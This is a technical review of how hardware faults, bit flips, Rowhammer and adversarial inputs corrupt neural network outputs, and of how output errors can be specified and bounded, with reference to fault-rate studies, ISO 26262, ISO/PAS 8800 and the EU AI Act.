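# Bounding the error of corrupted neural network outputs under hardware faults and adversarial disturbance

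## What corrupts a network's output, and what does containment mean?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, into an output, such as a label or a steering angle, by doing arithmetic on a large number of stored values. The output can be corrupted when a memory cell loses its value, a worn circuit multiplies incorrectly, or somebody tampers with the memory or the input. Engineers can try to keep every such disturbance from reaching the output. Bounding the output error is a more modest goal, which is to keep the output within a known distance of what an undisturbed machine would have produced, even when some disturbances get through. Work on this problem draws on fault-tolerant computing, the mathematics of how errors spread through a calculation, and formal verification, which is the study of how to prove properties of programs.

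### Layers, weights and the machine underneath

In a feedforward network, values pass through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies every value it receives by a weight, a number that training has set, then adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation function. Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, writes this as

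$$x_k = f\Big(\sum_j w_{kj}\,x_j - \theta_k\Big)$$

where the $x_j$ are the incoming values, the $w_{kj}$ the weights, $\theta_k$ a threshold and $f$ the activation function. The result $x_k$ is the neuron's activation, the value that it passes to the next layer. A common choice for $f$ is the rectifier (ReLU), which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and 0.25, and threshold 0. Its activation is 1. If something changes the second weight to 0.35, the activation becomes 1.2, and every neuron in the next layer receives the wrong value.

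How much such an error grows before it reaches the output depends on the functions it passes through. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. For f(x) = 3x the constant is 3, because moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.3. The rectifier's constant is 1, so any magnification in a rectifier network comes from the weights and the number of connections.

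The weights are stored in main memory. The processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) for large networks, copies them into caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip, and then into the arithmetic units that multiply and add. Control circuits schedule the work. A defect in any of these components can put a wrong number into the sum above.

### Faults and other disturbances

A fault is a physical or logical defect in the machine, and it may be harmless. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adopts a four-way classification from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. A fault is benign if the program's output stays the same, and corrected if the hardware detects and repairs it. In the third category, the hardware detects an error but cannot repair it. In the fourth, silent data corruption, the machine delivers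 a wrong result without any error signal.

Faults also differ in how long they last. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe transient faults as short-lived errors with an outside cause such as radiation. They trace internal faults, which may be permanent or come and go, to ageing parts and manufacturing defects. The standard example of a transient fault is the bit flip, in which one stored bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A charged particle can cause a bit flip by disturbing the charge in a memory cell. Lowering the supply voltage to save power can also cause one, because it reduces the electrical difference between a 0 and a 1.

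Other causes are deliberate. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that it flips bits in neighbouring rows, and an attacker can try to choose the bits that do the most damage. An attacker can also leave the machine intact and manipulate the input, altering an image slightly, perhaps too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network computes a very different output. The word disturbance covers failing hardware, altered memory and altered input.

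### How often hardware faults occur

The best current figures come from the clusters that train large language models (LLMs), where thousands of GPUs work on one calculation for weeks. Meta (2025) reports about one silent data corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for radiation-induced bit flips, an older problem. It attributes the silent data corruption to the denser silicon of modern accelerators. Meta gives no time period, so the figure is hard to convert into a rate.

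Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. Their detector ran during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident roughly every eight days. This fits Altenbernd and colleagues' report that silent corruption disrupted Google's training of its Gemini models every one to two weeks. The true rate at ByteDance was probably somewhat higher, because the detector checked only a sample of some computations. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

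Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same device, which points to permanent defects. But a permanent defect doesn't always produce errors. One GPU passed all offline tests after a reboot and failed again a month later. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance and found that only a quarter of the faults had shown up in tests before deployment, while 40% appeared after about a year of use. Clock speeds, temperatures and memory-error counts looked normal, and standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices.

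The two ByteDance studies differ on whether memory is a source of corruption. Zheng and colleagues rule it out in their cases because error-correcting codes (extra stored bits that let the hardware repair small errors) protect it. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to memory, where one bit of a 32-bit number changed between the GPU saving it and reading it back, and the error-correcting code raised no alarm. Even one such case makes it unsafe for a proof to assume that memory is protected. None of these rates carries over directly to the small chips that run control networks in vehicles or aircraft, which operate at different temperatures and voltages and, at altitude, are exposed to more radiation.

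### Why the position of a flipped bit matters

The damage from a flip depends on which bit it hits and how the machine encodes numbers. A quantised network stores its weights as small integers, each multiplied by a scale factor. In the usual 8-bit encoding, the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 85 is 01010101. Flipping the lowest bit gives 84, a small change. Flipping the top bit gives 11010101, which is 85 − 128 = −43. With a scale factor of 0.01, the weight changes from 0.85 to −0.43. That error is serious, but no single flip in the stored integer can change it by more than 128 steps.

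A 32-bit floating-point number has no comparable limit. It consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits (numbers 23 to 30) and 23 fraction bits, and for ordinary values it stands for

$$\pm\,1.\text{fraction} \times 2^{E-127}$$

where E is the integer in the exponent bits. For a weight of 0.5, E is 126, or 01111110. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by about 0.00000006. Flipping the top exponent bit turns E into 11111110, which is 254, and the weight into 2<sup>127</sup>, about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The flip has multiplied it by 2<sup>128</sup>. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, which in most networks means nearly all of them, so there are plenty of places where this can happen. For weights from 1 up to 2 the result is not even a number of any size, since E = 255 is reserved for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the marker for an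 invalid result.

Flips of this kind seem to be a small minority of the errors that failing circuits produce. Tung and colleagues simulated a data-center GPU down to its logic gates, fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, and compared the output of 63 small test programs with the correct output. Of some 600 million corrupted values, 51% had become zero, 48% were ordinary-looking wrong numbers, and 1% were infinite or NaN. Among the ordinary-looking numbers, exponent bits flipped least often. Fewer than 40% of these numbers had a single flipped bit, so the many studies that inject one flip at a time do not model most of these errors.

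Exponent flips can account for most of the harm even when they are rare. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a language model of 60 million parameters for 1,000 steps. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the model's final performance. Real defects can cause errors just as large. On one faulty GPU that Lei and colleagues studied, a multiplication with the correct result −8.58 × 10<sup>20</sup> occasionally returned a value near zero, a huge value with the wrong sign, or infinity.

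Theorists usually reduce this variety to two idealised failures: a crashed neuron, which sends zero, and a Byzantine neuron, which may send any value. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where it describes a component that can misbehave arbitrarily.

### Masking, recomputing, containing

A designer can deal with such errors in three ways. The first is to prevent or mask the fault, so that the output is exactly what it would have been without it. Error-correcting codes do this for small memory errors. Running everything three times and taking a majority vote does it for arithmetic, but by Tung and colleagues' count this takes three times the resources.

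Another approach is to detect the error and compute again. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes this for training: the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared intermediate checksums across devices. It replayed about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700. A training run can tolerate sixteen false alarms for every real one, but a flight controller that must send its actuators a command every few milliseconds may not have time to repeat anything. Recomputing also helps only if something has first flagged the computation as suspect.

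Containment keeps the output within a stated tolerance, with or without detection. The designer names a disturbance set D, the collection of disturbances that the guarantee covers, for example "any one bit flip in any weight". The designer also names a tolerance ε, the largest output error that the application accepts. If f(x) is the intended output for input x, and f<sub>d</sub>(x) the output under disturbance d, containment means

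$$|f_d(x) - f(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } d \text{ in } D$$

and for every input x that the guarantee covers. One simple means to this end is clipping, also called range restriction, which forces internal values back into a range fixed in advance, so that a weight of 10<sup>38</sup> can no longer send a value of 10<sup>38</sup> through the layers.

Containment limits how far a disturbance can move a network's output from what the undisturbed network would produce. If a steering network would output 4 degrees without a disturbance and ε is 2 degrees, containment allows 5.5 degrees and rules out 40. It does not guarantee that 4 degrees was the right angle for the road, because the undisturbed network may still make mistakes left over from training. The guarantee also applies only to disturbances in the specified set. A proof for one bit flip does not cover two, and simulations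 by Tung and colleagues suggest that defective logic often flips several bits at once.

A classifier outputs a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score, so a limited error may not change its choice. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. If no score can move by more than ε, the label cannot change when the margin exceeds 2ε. For example, scores of 3.0 and 2.2 give a margin of 0.8. If scores can move by at most 0.3, the worst case is 2.7 against 2.5, and the label stays the same. If they can move by 0.5, the worst case is 2.5 against 2.7, and the label may change.

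### From reliable machines to limited errors

John von Neumann gave the problem its first full treatment in his lectures at the California Institute of Technology, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952). Warren McCulloch, who had modelled nerve cells as logical elements, later recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that he and Walter Pitts had advised building nerve nets whose main functions were "little perturbed by small perturbations", and that von Neumann took the advice seriously.

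Von Neumann's basic device was the vote. Three copies of a machine receive the same input, and a majority element passes on the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy errs independently with probability η and the majority element itself fails with probability p, the new error probability is

$$p + (1-2p)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

Repeating the vote holds the error steady if p is below 1/6. At p = 8%, the error settles near 10%. At 1/6 or above, it approaches 50%. A general construction along these lines needed more reliable parts, with p below 0.73%, and roughly tripled their number for each further step in the longest chain of operations. Von Neumann called it impractical and turned to multiplexing, in which a bundle of many lines carries each signal. With 1,000 lines and a critical level of 10%, at least 900 active lines mean "yes" and at most 100 mean "no"; anything between counts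 as a malfunction. Restoring elements along the way push a drifting bundle back towards one of the extremes. The aim was still a correct answer, but individual lines could now be wrong as long as their share stayed under a limit.

Conventional fault-tolerant machines rely on error confinement, which means that an error must not spread beyond the unit in which it arose. Piuri explains that a neural network cannot meet this requirement in its usual form because computation is spread over the whole network, so one wrong activation affects everything downstream. Researchers working on neural hardware in the 1990s therefore relaxed the requirement. A faulty unit could keep influencing the rest of the network, provided that its output stayed consistent with a stated assumption about errors. For instance, it could hold a fixed value once the system had found the neuron faulty. In the same period,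 Clay and Séquin derived a bound on the output error that failed neurons can cause.

Piuri tested the then-common belief that neural networks are inherently fault tolerant, using small networks that sorted patterns into six classes. An error in a single weight usually had little effect, but a single faulty neuron often caused many misclassifications, and retraining the damaged network reduced the errors without eliminating them. Piuri also objected that existing techniques assumed small errors, which digital hardware does not guarantee, as the exponent example above shows. In his design procedure, the designer first sets a precise bound on the output error for the application, then checks by analysis or simulation whether the network stays within that bound under the expected faults, and adds protective hardware only where it does not.

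## How is the acceptable range of error specified?

Piuri's design procedure begins with a precise bound on the output error, which requires more than a number. For example, "the steering angle stays within 2 degrees" could mean within 2 degrees of the undisturbed network's output or of the angle the road requires. It could also hold for every possible bit flip or only for most of them.

### The parts of a specification

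Besides the disturbance set D and the tolerance ε, a full specification names the set X of inputs that the guarantee covers, a measure of output error, and whether the guarantee holds always or with a stated probability. Writing "dist" for the chosen measure, the general form is

$$\text{dist}\big(f_d(x),\, f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } X \text{ and every } d \text{ in } D$$

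For a network with one output, dist is the absolute difference. With several outputs, whether an error is acceptable can depend on how it is measured. If a disturbance moves each of 100 outputs by 0.1, the largest single change is 0.1, the Euclidean distance (the root of the summed squares) is 1, and the sum of the absolute changes is 10. This disturbance is within a tolerance of 0.5 if the designer uses the largest change, but exceeds it under either of the other measures.

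*Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications* (Alam, Bag and colleagues, 2019) specifies all of these parts for a small network that computes one step of the AES encryption standard. The input is a single byte, so X has only 256 members. D allows an attacker to change one weight or bias per execution to any value its storage can hold, but not interfere with training. An output counts as wrong if the network picks the wrong byte. The researchers tried all 264,011,776 combinations of parameter, faulty value and input, and 6,978 of them gave a wrong byte.

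Nobody can check a vision network on every possible image, because there are far too many. Its specification has to cover either a finite set of test images, which gives no assurance about any other image, or a whole region of inputs, which requires a proof.

### Five versions of the requirement

The general form measures deviation from the undisturbed output. It is the easiest version to analyse because f is the network itself, so the analysis does not require knowing the correct output.

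A second version measures deviation from the true target t(x), for example the steering angle that the road requires. The network's ordinary error then uses up part of the tolerance:

$$|f_d(x) - t(x)| \le |f_d(x) - f(x)| + |f(x) - t(x)|$$

The acceptable range can be a limit on total error, including the error the network makes without any disturbance. If the application accepts a total error of 2 degrees and the undisturbed network can be wrong by up to 0.5 degrees, disturbances may add at most 1.5 degrees. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui use this kind of limit in their theory of failing neurons. It is closer to what a user cares about, but it requires a bound on the undisturbed network's error, and for camera images engineers usually know that error only on test data.

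For a classifier, the requirement can be that the predicted label stays the same. This is guaranteed if every score moves by less than half the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. If those scores are 3.0 and 2.6, the margin is 0.4, so the label cannot change if every score moves by less than 0.2.

Half the margin is the limit when all scores can move against each other. Alam and colleagues derived less strict limits for a single damaged parameter. An error δ in the weight from hidden neuron j to a wrong label k changes only that label's score, so the whole margin is available:

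$$\delta < \frac{y_c - y_k}{h_j}$$

Here y<sub>c</sub> is the score of the correct label, y<sub>k</sub> is the score of the wrong label, and h<sub>j</sub> is the hidden neuron's activation. With a margin of 0.4 and an activation of 2, the weight can grow by almost 0.2 before the label changes. If the activation is 0, no finite error in this weight has any effect. An error in the hidden neuron itself reaches every score, so only the difference between its outgoing weights matters. If those weights are 0.9 to the wrong label and 0.4 to the correct one, the neuron's activation can rise by almost 0.8 before the label changes. The researchers then trained networks with a penalty on large weights to find one that came closer to meeting these conditions. The share of faults that produced a wrong byte fell from about 1 in 38,000 to about 1 in 8 million.

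A fourth version requires the disturbed output f<sub>d</sub>(x) to lie in a fixed safe set S, whatever the undisturbed output f(x) would have been. For example, S might contain all steering commands between −30 and 30 degrees. A simple circuit can check this while the car is driving, since it needs neither the undisturbed output nor the right answer. But a command of 30 degrees passes the check even when the right command is 4 degrees.

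The last version limits a probability or an average:

$$\Pr\big[\text{dist}(f_d(x), f(x)) > \varepsilon\big] \le p$$

or an expected loss below some value. It needs a probability distribution over the disturbances. Engineers can estimate one for random hardware faults, but an attacker who picks the most damaging bit doesn't follow it. Averages also hide rare disasters. A mean steering error of 0.01 degrees is compatible with an error of 100 degrees once in 10,000 commands.

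### Worst-case loss and input faults

Wu, Wang and Grama (2024), in *A Theory of Fault-Tolerant Learning*, combine a worst case over faults with an average over inputs. For a model h<sub>w</sub> with weights w, let U(h<sub>w</sub>) be the set of all functions that the machine might compute instead when a fault occurs. Let the loss ℓ be a number for how bad an output is when the correct answer is y. The adversarial faulty-loss is

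$$\ell_U(h_w; x, y) = \sup_{h \in U(h_w)} \ell(h(x), y)$$

where "sup" picks out the worst value in the set. For random faults, the average over a known distribution of faults replaces the worst value. The definition also allows a mixed case, in which an adversary picks the worst of several fault distributions. This suits a designer who knows that faults are random but not how likely each one is.

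A model's fault-tolerant risk is its average faulty-loss over the inputs it will receive. A low risk is a weaker guarantee than the general form above. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, a risk of 0.001 means that for one input in a thousand, some fault in the set produces a wrong label (or the label was already wrong without a fault).

Wu and colleagues study how many training examples a learner needs to find a model whose risk is close to the lowest available. For random faults, the standard upper bound for learning without faults still holds. For adversarial faults, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to B, the number of faulty functions per model, even when the models are very simple. In their proof, each model has B weak spots, which are inputs on which a fault can make its answer wrong. The weak spots are numbers from 1 to 3B, and every possible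 choice of B of them belongs to some model. Only 2B of the 3B numbers ever occur as inputs, and the learner isn't told which. One model is perfect because its weak spots are exactly the numbers that never occur. But B examples don't reveal which of the remaining numbers never occur, so on average at least half of the chosen model's weak spots are numbers that do occur, which makes the risk at least 1/4.

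B is large in practice. A network with a million 8-bit weights has eight million possible single-bit flips. The result is a worst case, though, and the structure of real faults can help. For networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, and faults that delete any subset of connections, Wu and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with network size, although the number of subsets doubles with each connection. They guarantee only that the learned model comes close to the most fault-tolerant one in its class, which may itself be fragile.

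The same definition can describe a manipulated input. If an attacker replaces x with x′, the effect is the same as if the machine had computed a different function that returns h<sub>w</sub>(x′) when given x. The bounds do not automatically apply to this function, because the theorems assume it belongs to the original class of models and it may not.

Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, proposed treating adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead a network, as external faults. They define a fault-tolerant system as one that performs within its specification despite faults. In safety-critical uses, its performance should also decline gradually as faults become more severe, which error rates at a single attack strength cannot show. They therefore attacked two copies of a small house-number classifier with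 increasing strength, one trained with a penalty on large weights and one without, and measured how many bits of information each copy's predictions still carried about the true digit. The penalised copy was less accurate on clean images (90% against 94%), but under an attack that pushed each digit towards the next one up, it lost information more gradually and lost at most about 0.5 bits, against 0.75 for the other copy.

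At the strongest settings, the attack changed the images so much that a 5 in effect became a 6. Accuracy, still scored against 5, fell to zero, while the information rose to its maximum. Requiring the label to stay unchanged over too large a disturbance set would therefore force the classifier to give wrong answers. However, information can't replace a label requirement, because a classifier that reads every 5 as a 6 and every 6 as a 7 would also reach the maximum. The curves describe the attacks that Galloway and colleagues ran on 1,000 images and give no guarantee against other attacks.

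### Three hard cases

An output can meet the error specification and still be unsafe. Suppose the undisturbed network steers past a barrier at 6 degrees, and any angle above 7.5 degrees hits it. With a tolerance ε of 2 degrees, a disturbed command of 7.8 degrees is acceptable but causes a crash. The command is also acceptable if error is measured from a true target of 6 degrees, or if the specification is a fixed safe set of −30 to 30 degrees. A limit on the probability of exceeding ε doesn't count this error, because it is only 1.8 degrees. A safe set that changes with the situation, such as "all angles that keep the car at least a metre from any obstacle", would exclude the command, but another component would have to compute that set correctly from the sensor data. Similarly, requiring a classifier's label to stay unchanged preserves the undisturbed network's mistakes, such as classifying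 a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

Large errors can also be harmless. A steering error of 40 degrees has no effect in a parked car, but both versions of the deviation criterion reject it, so the designer may add unnecessary protection. Similarly, if the score of the correct label rises from 3.0 to 300, the deviation is large but the label stays the same. An expected loss can handle such cases if the loss reflects actual harm, which is hard to quantify. The Ranger study of clipping in steering networks reports results for several thresholds of steering error instead of choosing one.

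The third case is small errors that add up in a control loop. Let e<sub>k</sub> be a car's sideways distance from its intended path after k commands. Suppose each command removes a tenth of the existing deviation, while a disturbance can add up to 1 cm:

$$|e_{k+1}| \le 0.9\,|e_k| + 1\text{ cm}$$

Suppose errors in the network's output can push a car at most ε = 1 cm further off its path with each command, and a fraction a = 0.9 of the existing deviation remains after each command. A car that starts on its path then never strays more than ε/(1 − a) = 10 cm. If the control loop corrects nothing, perhaps because the fault has also corrupted the car's estimate of its position, a is 1 and the deviation has no limit. At 50 commands a second, it can reach 10 metres in 20 seconds. A permanent defect is especially dangerous without correction because it may push the car in the same direction every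 time.

None of the five versions covers accumulated error, because each applies to one output at a time. A designer has to analyse the whole loop to derive how much error a single command may contain. The set X also has to include inputs that the network would never receive in an undisturbed run, because one disturbed command leaves the car in a slightly different place.

### Acceptable and predictable

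An error is acceptable if the application can tolerate it. For a steering network, that depends on the vehicle, the road and whatever else can correct the mistake, so it can't be determined from the network alone. An error is predictable if a bound on it is known in advance. That bound depends on the network, the machine and the disturbance set. Suppose an engineer proves that no single bit flip moves the steering angle by more than 50 degrees. The error is predictable, but 50 degrees is unacceptable. Another network might never deviate by more than 1 degree in a million injected flips. Those errors are acceptable, but they don't establish a bound on the next one. Containment requires a known bound no larger than ε, the largest acceptable error.

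### What standards and law require

ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU's AI Act all leave it to the developer to set ε, the numerical limit on a network's output error.

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, sets numerical targets for how often hardware may fail, not for how large an output error may be. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the targets for random hardware failures as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Texas Instruments (2020) also lists ASIL D targets of at least 99% for protection against faults that are dangerous on their own and at least 90% for protection against hidden faults that become dangerous in combination with another.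 For comparison, Lei and colleagues found one incident of silent corruption per 1.9 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or about 530 FIT, although data-centre GPUs are not automotive parts.

The permitted failure rate for a neural network chip is even lower, because the chip shares the 10 FIT with the rest of the hardware. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) allots the chip 0.12 to 0.27 FIT, depending on its area, and converts this into a permitted rate of silent data corruption per run of the network. The paper reports a rate of about 10<sup>−16</sup> for the smallest configuration, but its inputs of 0.12 FIT and 0.3 milliseconds per run give 10<sup>−17</sup>. With either figure, it matters greatly whether every corrupted output counts as a failure or only those whose error exceeds a tolerance.

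ISO 26262 lets the developer define which errors are unacceptable. The hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2018) applies its FIT targets to violations of a "safety goal", which the developer formulates for the vehicle. A safety goal could include an output bound, for instance that the steering error must not exceed 2 degrees for more than 50 milliseconds. The standard also requires safety mechanisms to act within a fault-tolerant time interval, since a brief error may do no harm. The FIT target isn't always compulsory, because developers may instead examine each possible cause of a violation separately. The standard doesn't cover nominal performance, including the mistakes of an undisturbed network. Its failure rates don't apply to software either. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), safety standards set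 no such rates for software because it fails systematically, not at random. The paper argues for giving components built from data their own probabilistic target.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, fills part of this gap. It addresses both hardware errors and "output insufficiencies", the shortcomings of a model running as designed. The final draft put to a vote (ISO, 2024) has clauses on restricting these insufficiencies, designing metrics and thresholds, and the role of quantitative targets. These clauses guide developers in choosing a threshold. ISO lists both ISO/PAS 8800 and the hardware part of ISO 26262 as due for revision.

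The AI Act is less specific. Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. A separate paragraph requires resilience against attacks, including adversarial examples. Providers must declare their system's accuracy, but no provision sets a maximum output error, and "as resilient as possible" doesn't specify how small an error must be. The closest equivalent to a safe set is in recital 75, an explanatory passage reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It suggests mechanisms that safely stop a system operating outside "certain predetermined boundaries", but doesn't specify the boundaries.

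*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) finds that the Act defines robustness and the methods for assessing it too vaguely to show providers how to comply. Harmonised European standards are supposed to supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that follows such a standard will have a presumption of conformity once the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it. The standard on accuracy and robustness, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is still a draft. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes how to select and apply formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust, but its scope does not include a required level of robustness.

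Article 15 does not apply yet. An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 15 will not bind carmakers directly. The European Commission's *Article 109* page shows that EU vehicle law only requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements "into account" when it adopts detailed rules for AI safety components. Similar provisions cover aircraft. The 2026 amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and obliged the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. Any binding European rule on the robustness of control networks in cars, aircraft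 and industrial robots will therefore have to come from the law of each sector.

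## How far can failed neurons and weights move the output?

The damage from a failed neuron depends on what it sends instead of its normal value and on how heavily the rest of the network weights that value. A designer who can limit both can calculate an upper bound on the output error from the weights alone.

### Many small contributions

Clay and Séquin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, studied networks that approximate a continuous function in analogue hardware. They pointed out that a failed neuron can get stuck at one of the supply voltages, the extreme values in the circuit, which causes a much larger error than losing its output entirely.

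Their remedy was to use many more hidden neurons (the neurons between input and output) and to cap each one's contribution at a small fraction of the output. They used Gaussian neurons, which respond strongly only to inputs near one point. Where the function needs a large output, several neurons are centered at the same point and their contributions add up. Suppose four neurons contribute 0.25 each to an output of 1. If one outputs zero instead, the total falls by a quarter, and if one sticks at −0.25, the total falls by half. With 100 neurons contributing 0.01 each, the same faults reduce the total by 1% and 2%. Because the contributions are equal, the error hardly depends on which neuron fails.

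### Crashed neurons in a single layer

*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) develops a general theory of this kind. It considers hardware in which every neuron is a separate physical component that can fail independently. It rules out retraining after a failure, because a system such as a flight controller can't pause for it. The intact network approximates a target function F, whose values lie between 0 and 1, to within ε′. After the failures, the network must still be within ε of F, so the failures may move the output by at most ε − ε′.

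This slack exists because most networks are larger than they need to be. A network with the fewest neurons needed to reach accuracy ε cannot lose any of them and keep that accuracy, since otherwise a smaller network would also reach ε.

With one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of the activations:

$$F_{neu}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, y_i(x)$$

The theory assumes an activation function such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose output lies between 0 and 1, so no activation y<sub>i</sub> exceeds 1. When a neuron crashes, its term disappears from the sum. If w<sub>m</sub> is the largest output weight in magnitude, each lost term is at most w<sub>m</sub>, and n crashes move the output by at most n·w<sub>m</sub>. The network was already wrong by up to ε′, so its total error is at most ε′ + n·w<sub>m</sub>. This stays within ε as long as

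$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w_m}$$

which completes the proof. With ε = 0.1, ε′ = 0.04 and w<sub>m</sub> = 0.02, the network tolerates any three crashes.

The formula also shows the effect of Clay and Séquin's extra neurons. If a designer replaces every neuron with two copies and halves the output weights, the network computes the same function, w<sub>m</sub> falls to 0.01, and the network tolerates six crashes instead of three. But the share of neurons that can crash is the same as before, because the network has twice as many neurons.

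### A neuron that can send anything

If there is no limit on the values a Byzantine neuron can send, a single one is enough to make any network fail. Suppose the neuron is in the last hidden layer and has a nonzero output weight w. The network's output is R + w·v, where v is the value the neuron sends and R is the sum of all other contributions. Since R is fixed for a given input, a large enough v pushes the output more than ε away from the target, however small w is. Flipping one exponent bit can produce a v of 10<sup>38</sup>, which shifts the output by 10<sup>34</sup> even if w is only 0.0001.

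El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume that no connection can carry a value larger than some cap C. They justify this with findings from biophysics that real synapses have limited capacity. In a digital machine, the number format sets a cap, but for 32-bit floating-point numbers it is about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is far too high to give a useful error bound unless clipping lowers it.

### How an error spreads through several layers

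In a deeper network, healthy neurons in the later layers pass the error on. For a network with L hidden layers, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui bound the resulting output error by a quantity that they call forward error propagation:

$$\text{Fep} = C \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l\, K^{L-l}\, w^{(L+1)} \prod_{l'=l+1}^{L} (N_{l'} - f_{l'})\, w^{(l')}$$

Layer l has N<sub>l</sub> neurons, of which f<sub>l</sub> have failed. w<sup>(l)</sup> is the largest weight on the connections into layer l, and w<sup>(L+1)</sup> is the largest output weight. K is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function.

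Following one error of size C through the network explains the factors. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the error by a weight of at most w<sup>(l+1)</sup>, and the activation function then magnifies the result by at most K. All N − f healthy neurons in that layer may be wrong by this amount in the same direction, so the next sum can be wrong by N − f times as much. This repeats in every layer until the output node adds up the errors, each multiplied by at most w<sup>(L+1)</sup>. The count N − f excludes failed neurons because the formula already includes the worst case for what they send. The sum over l adds the effects of failures in different layers. If Fep is no larger than ε − ε′, the network tolerates the failures.

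For example, one neuron might fail in a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The failed neuron can send any value from 0 to 1, so it is wrong by at most 1. In one version of the network, all weights are at most 0.1 and K is 0.25, the value for the standard sigmoid. In the other, weights go up to 0.5 and K is 1, which makes the activation function four times as steep.

| Position of the failed neuron | Weights 0.1, K = 0.25 | Weights 0.5, K = 1 |
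|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.25 × 0.1 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 1 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A layer shrinks an error that crosses it if the product K × N × w for that layer is below 1, and magnifies the error if the product is above 1. In the first network, which has small weights, the product is 0.25 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.25, so a failure in layer 1 is less harmful than one in layer 2. In the second network, which has large weights, the product is 1 × 10 × 0.5 = 5, so a failure in layer 1 is five times as harmful as one in layer 2.

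This makes the bound very sensitive to depth. With ten layers instead of two, the error from a failure in layer 1 crosses nine layers, and the bound falls to about 0.0000004 for the first network and rises to almost a million for the second. But no failure in a hidden layer can move the second network's output by more than 5, because that output is a weighted sum of ten activations between 0 and 1, with weights of at most 0.5. The bound is far too large because the formula uses the same steepness everywhere on the activation function, although a sigmoid levels off.

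Designers can lower the bound by using smaller weights, but the network then needs more neurons to produce the same output. They can also use a flatter activation function, but it separates inputs less sharply, which can slow training.

### A gap in the proof

The formula needs a correction when a failed neuron can send values outside its normal range. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui define C as a cap on the value the neuron sends, but the network propagates the deviation, which is the difference between that value and the normal one. The first step of their proof uses the sent value where it should use the deviation.

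Suppose C is 1 and a neuron that should send 0.9 sends −1, a deviation of 1.9. With an output weight of 0.1, the output moves by 0.19, although the formula gives a limit of 0.1. Replacing C with C + 1 corrects the bound for neurons whose normal output lies between 0 and 1. The figures in the table don't need correcting, because a neuron restricted to values from 0 to 1 can't deviate by more than 1. The bound for crashes doesn't need correcting either.

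### Wrong weights and rounding errors

Errors in weights can be treated the same way. If a weight is wrong by δ and the neuron feeding it outputs at most 1, the receiving neuron's sum is wrong by at most δ and its activation by at most K·δ. The error then spreads as if the receiving neuron had failed.

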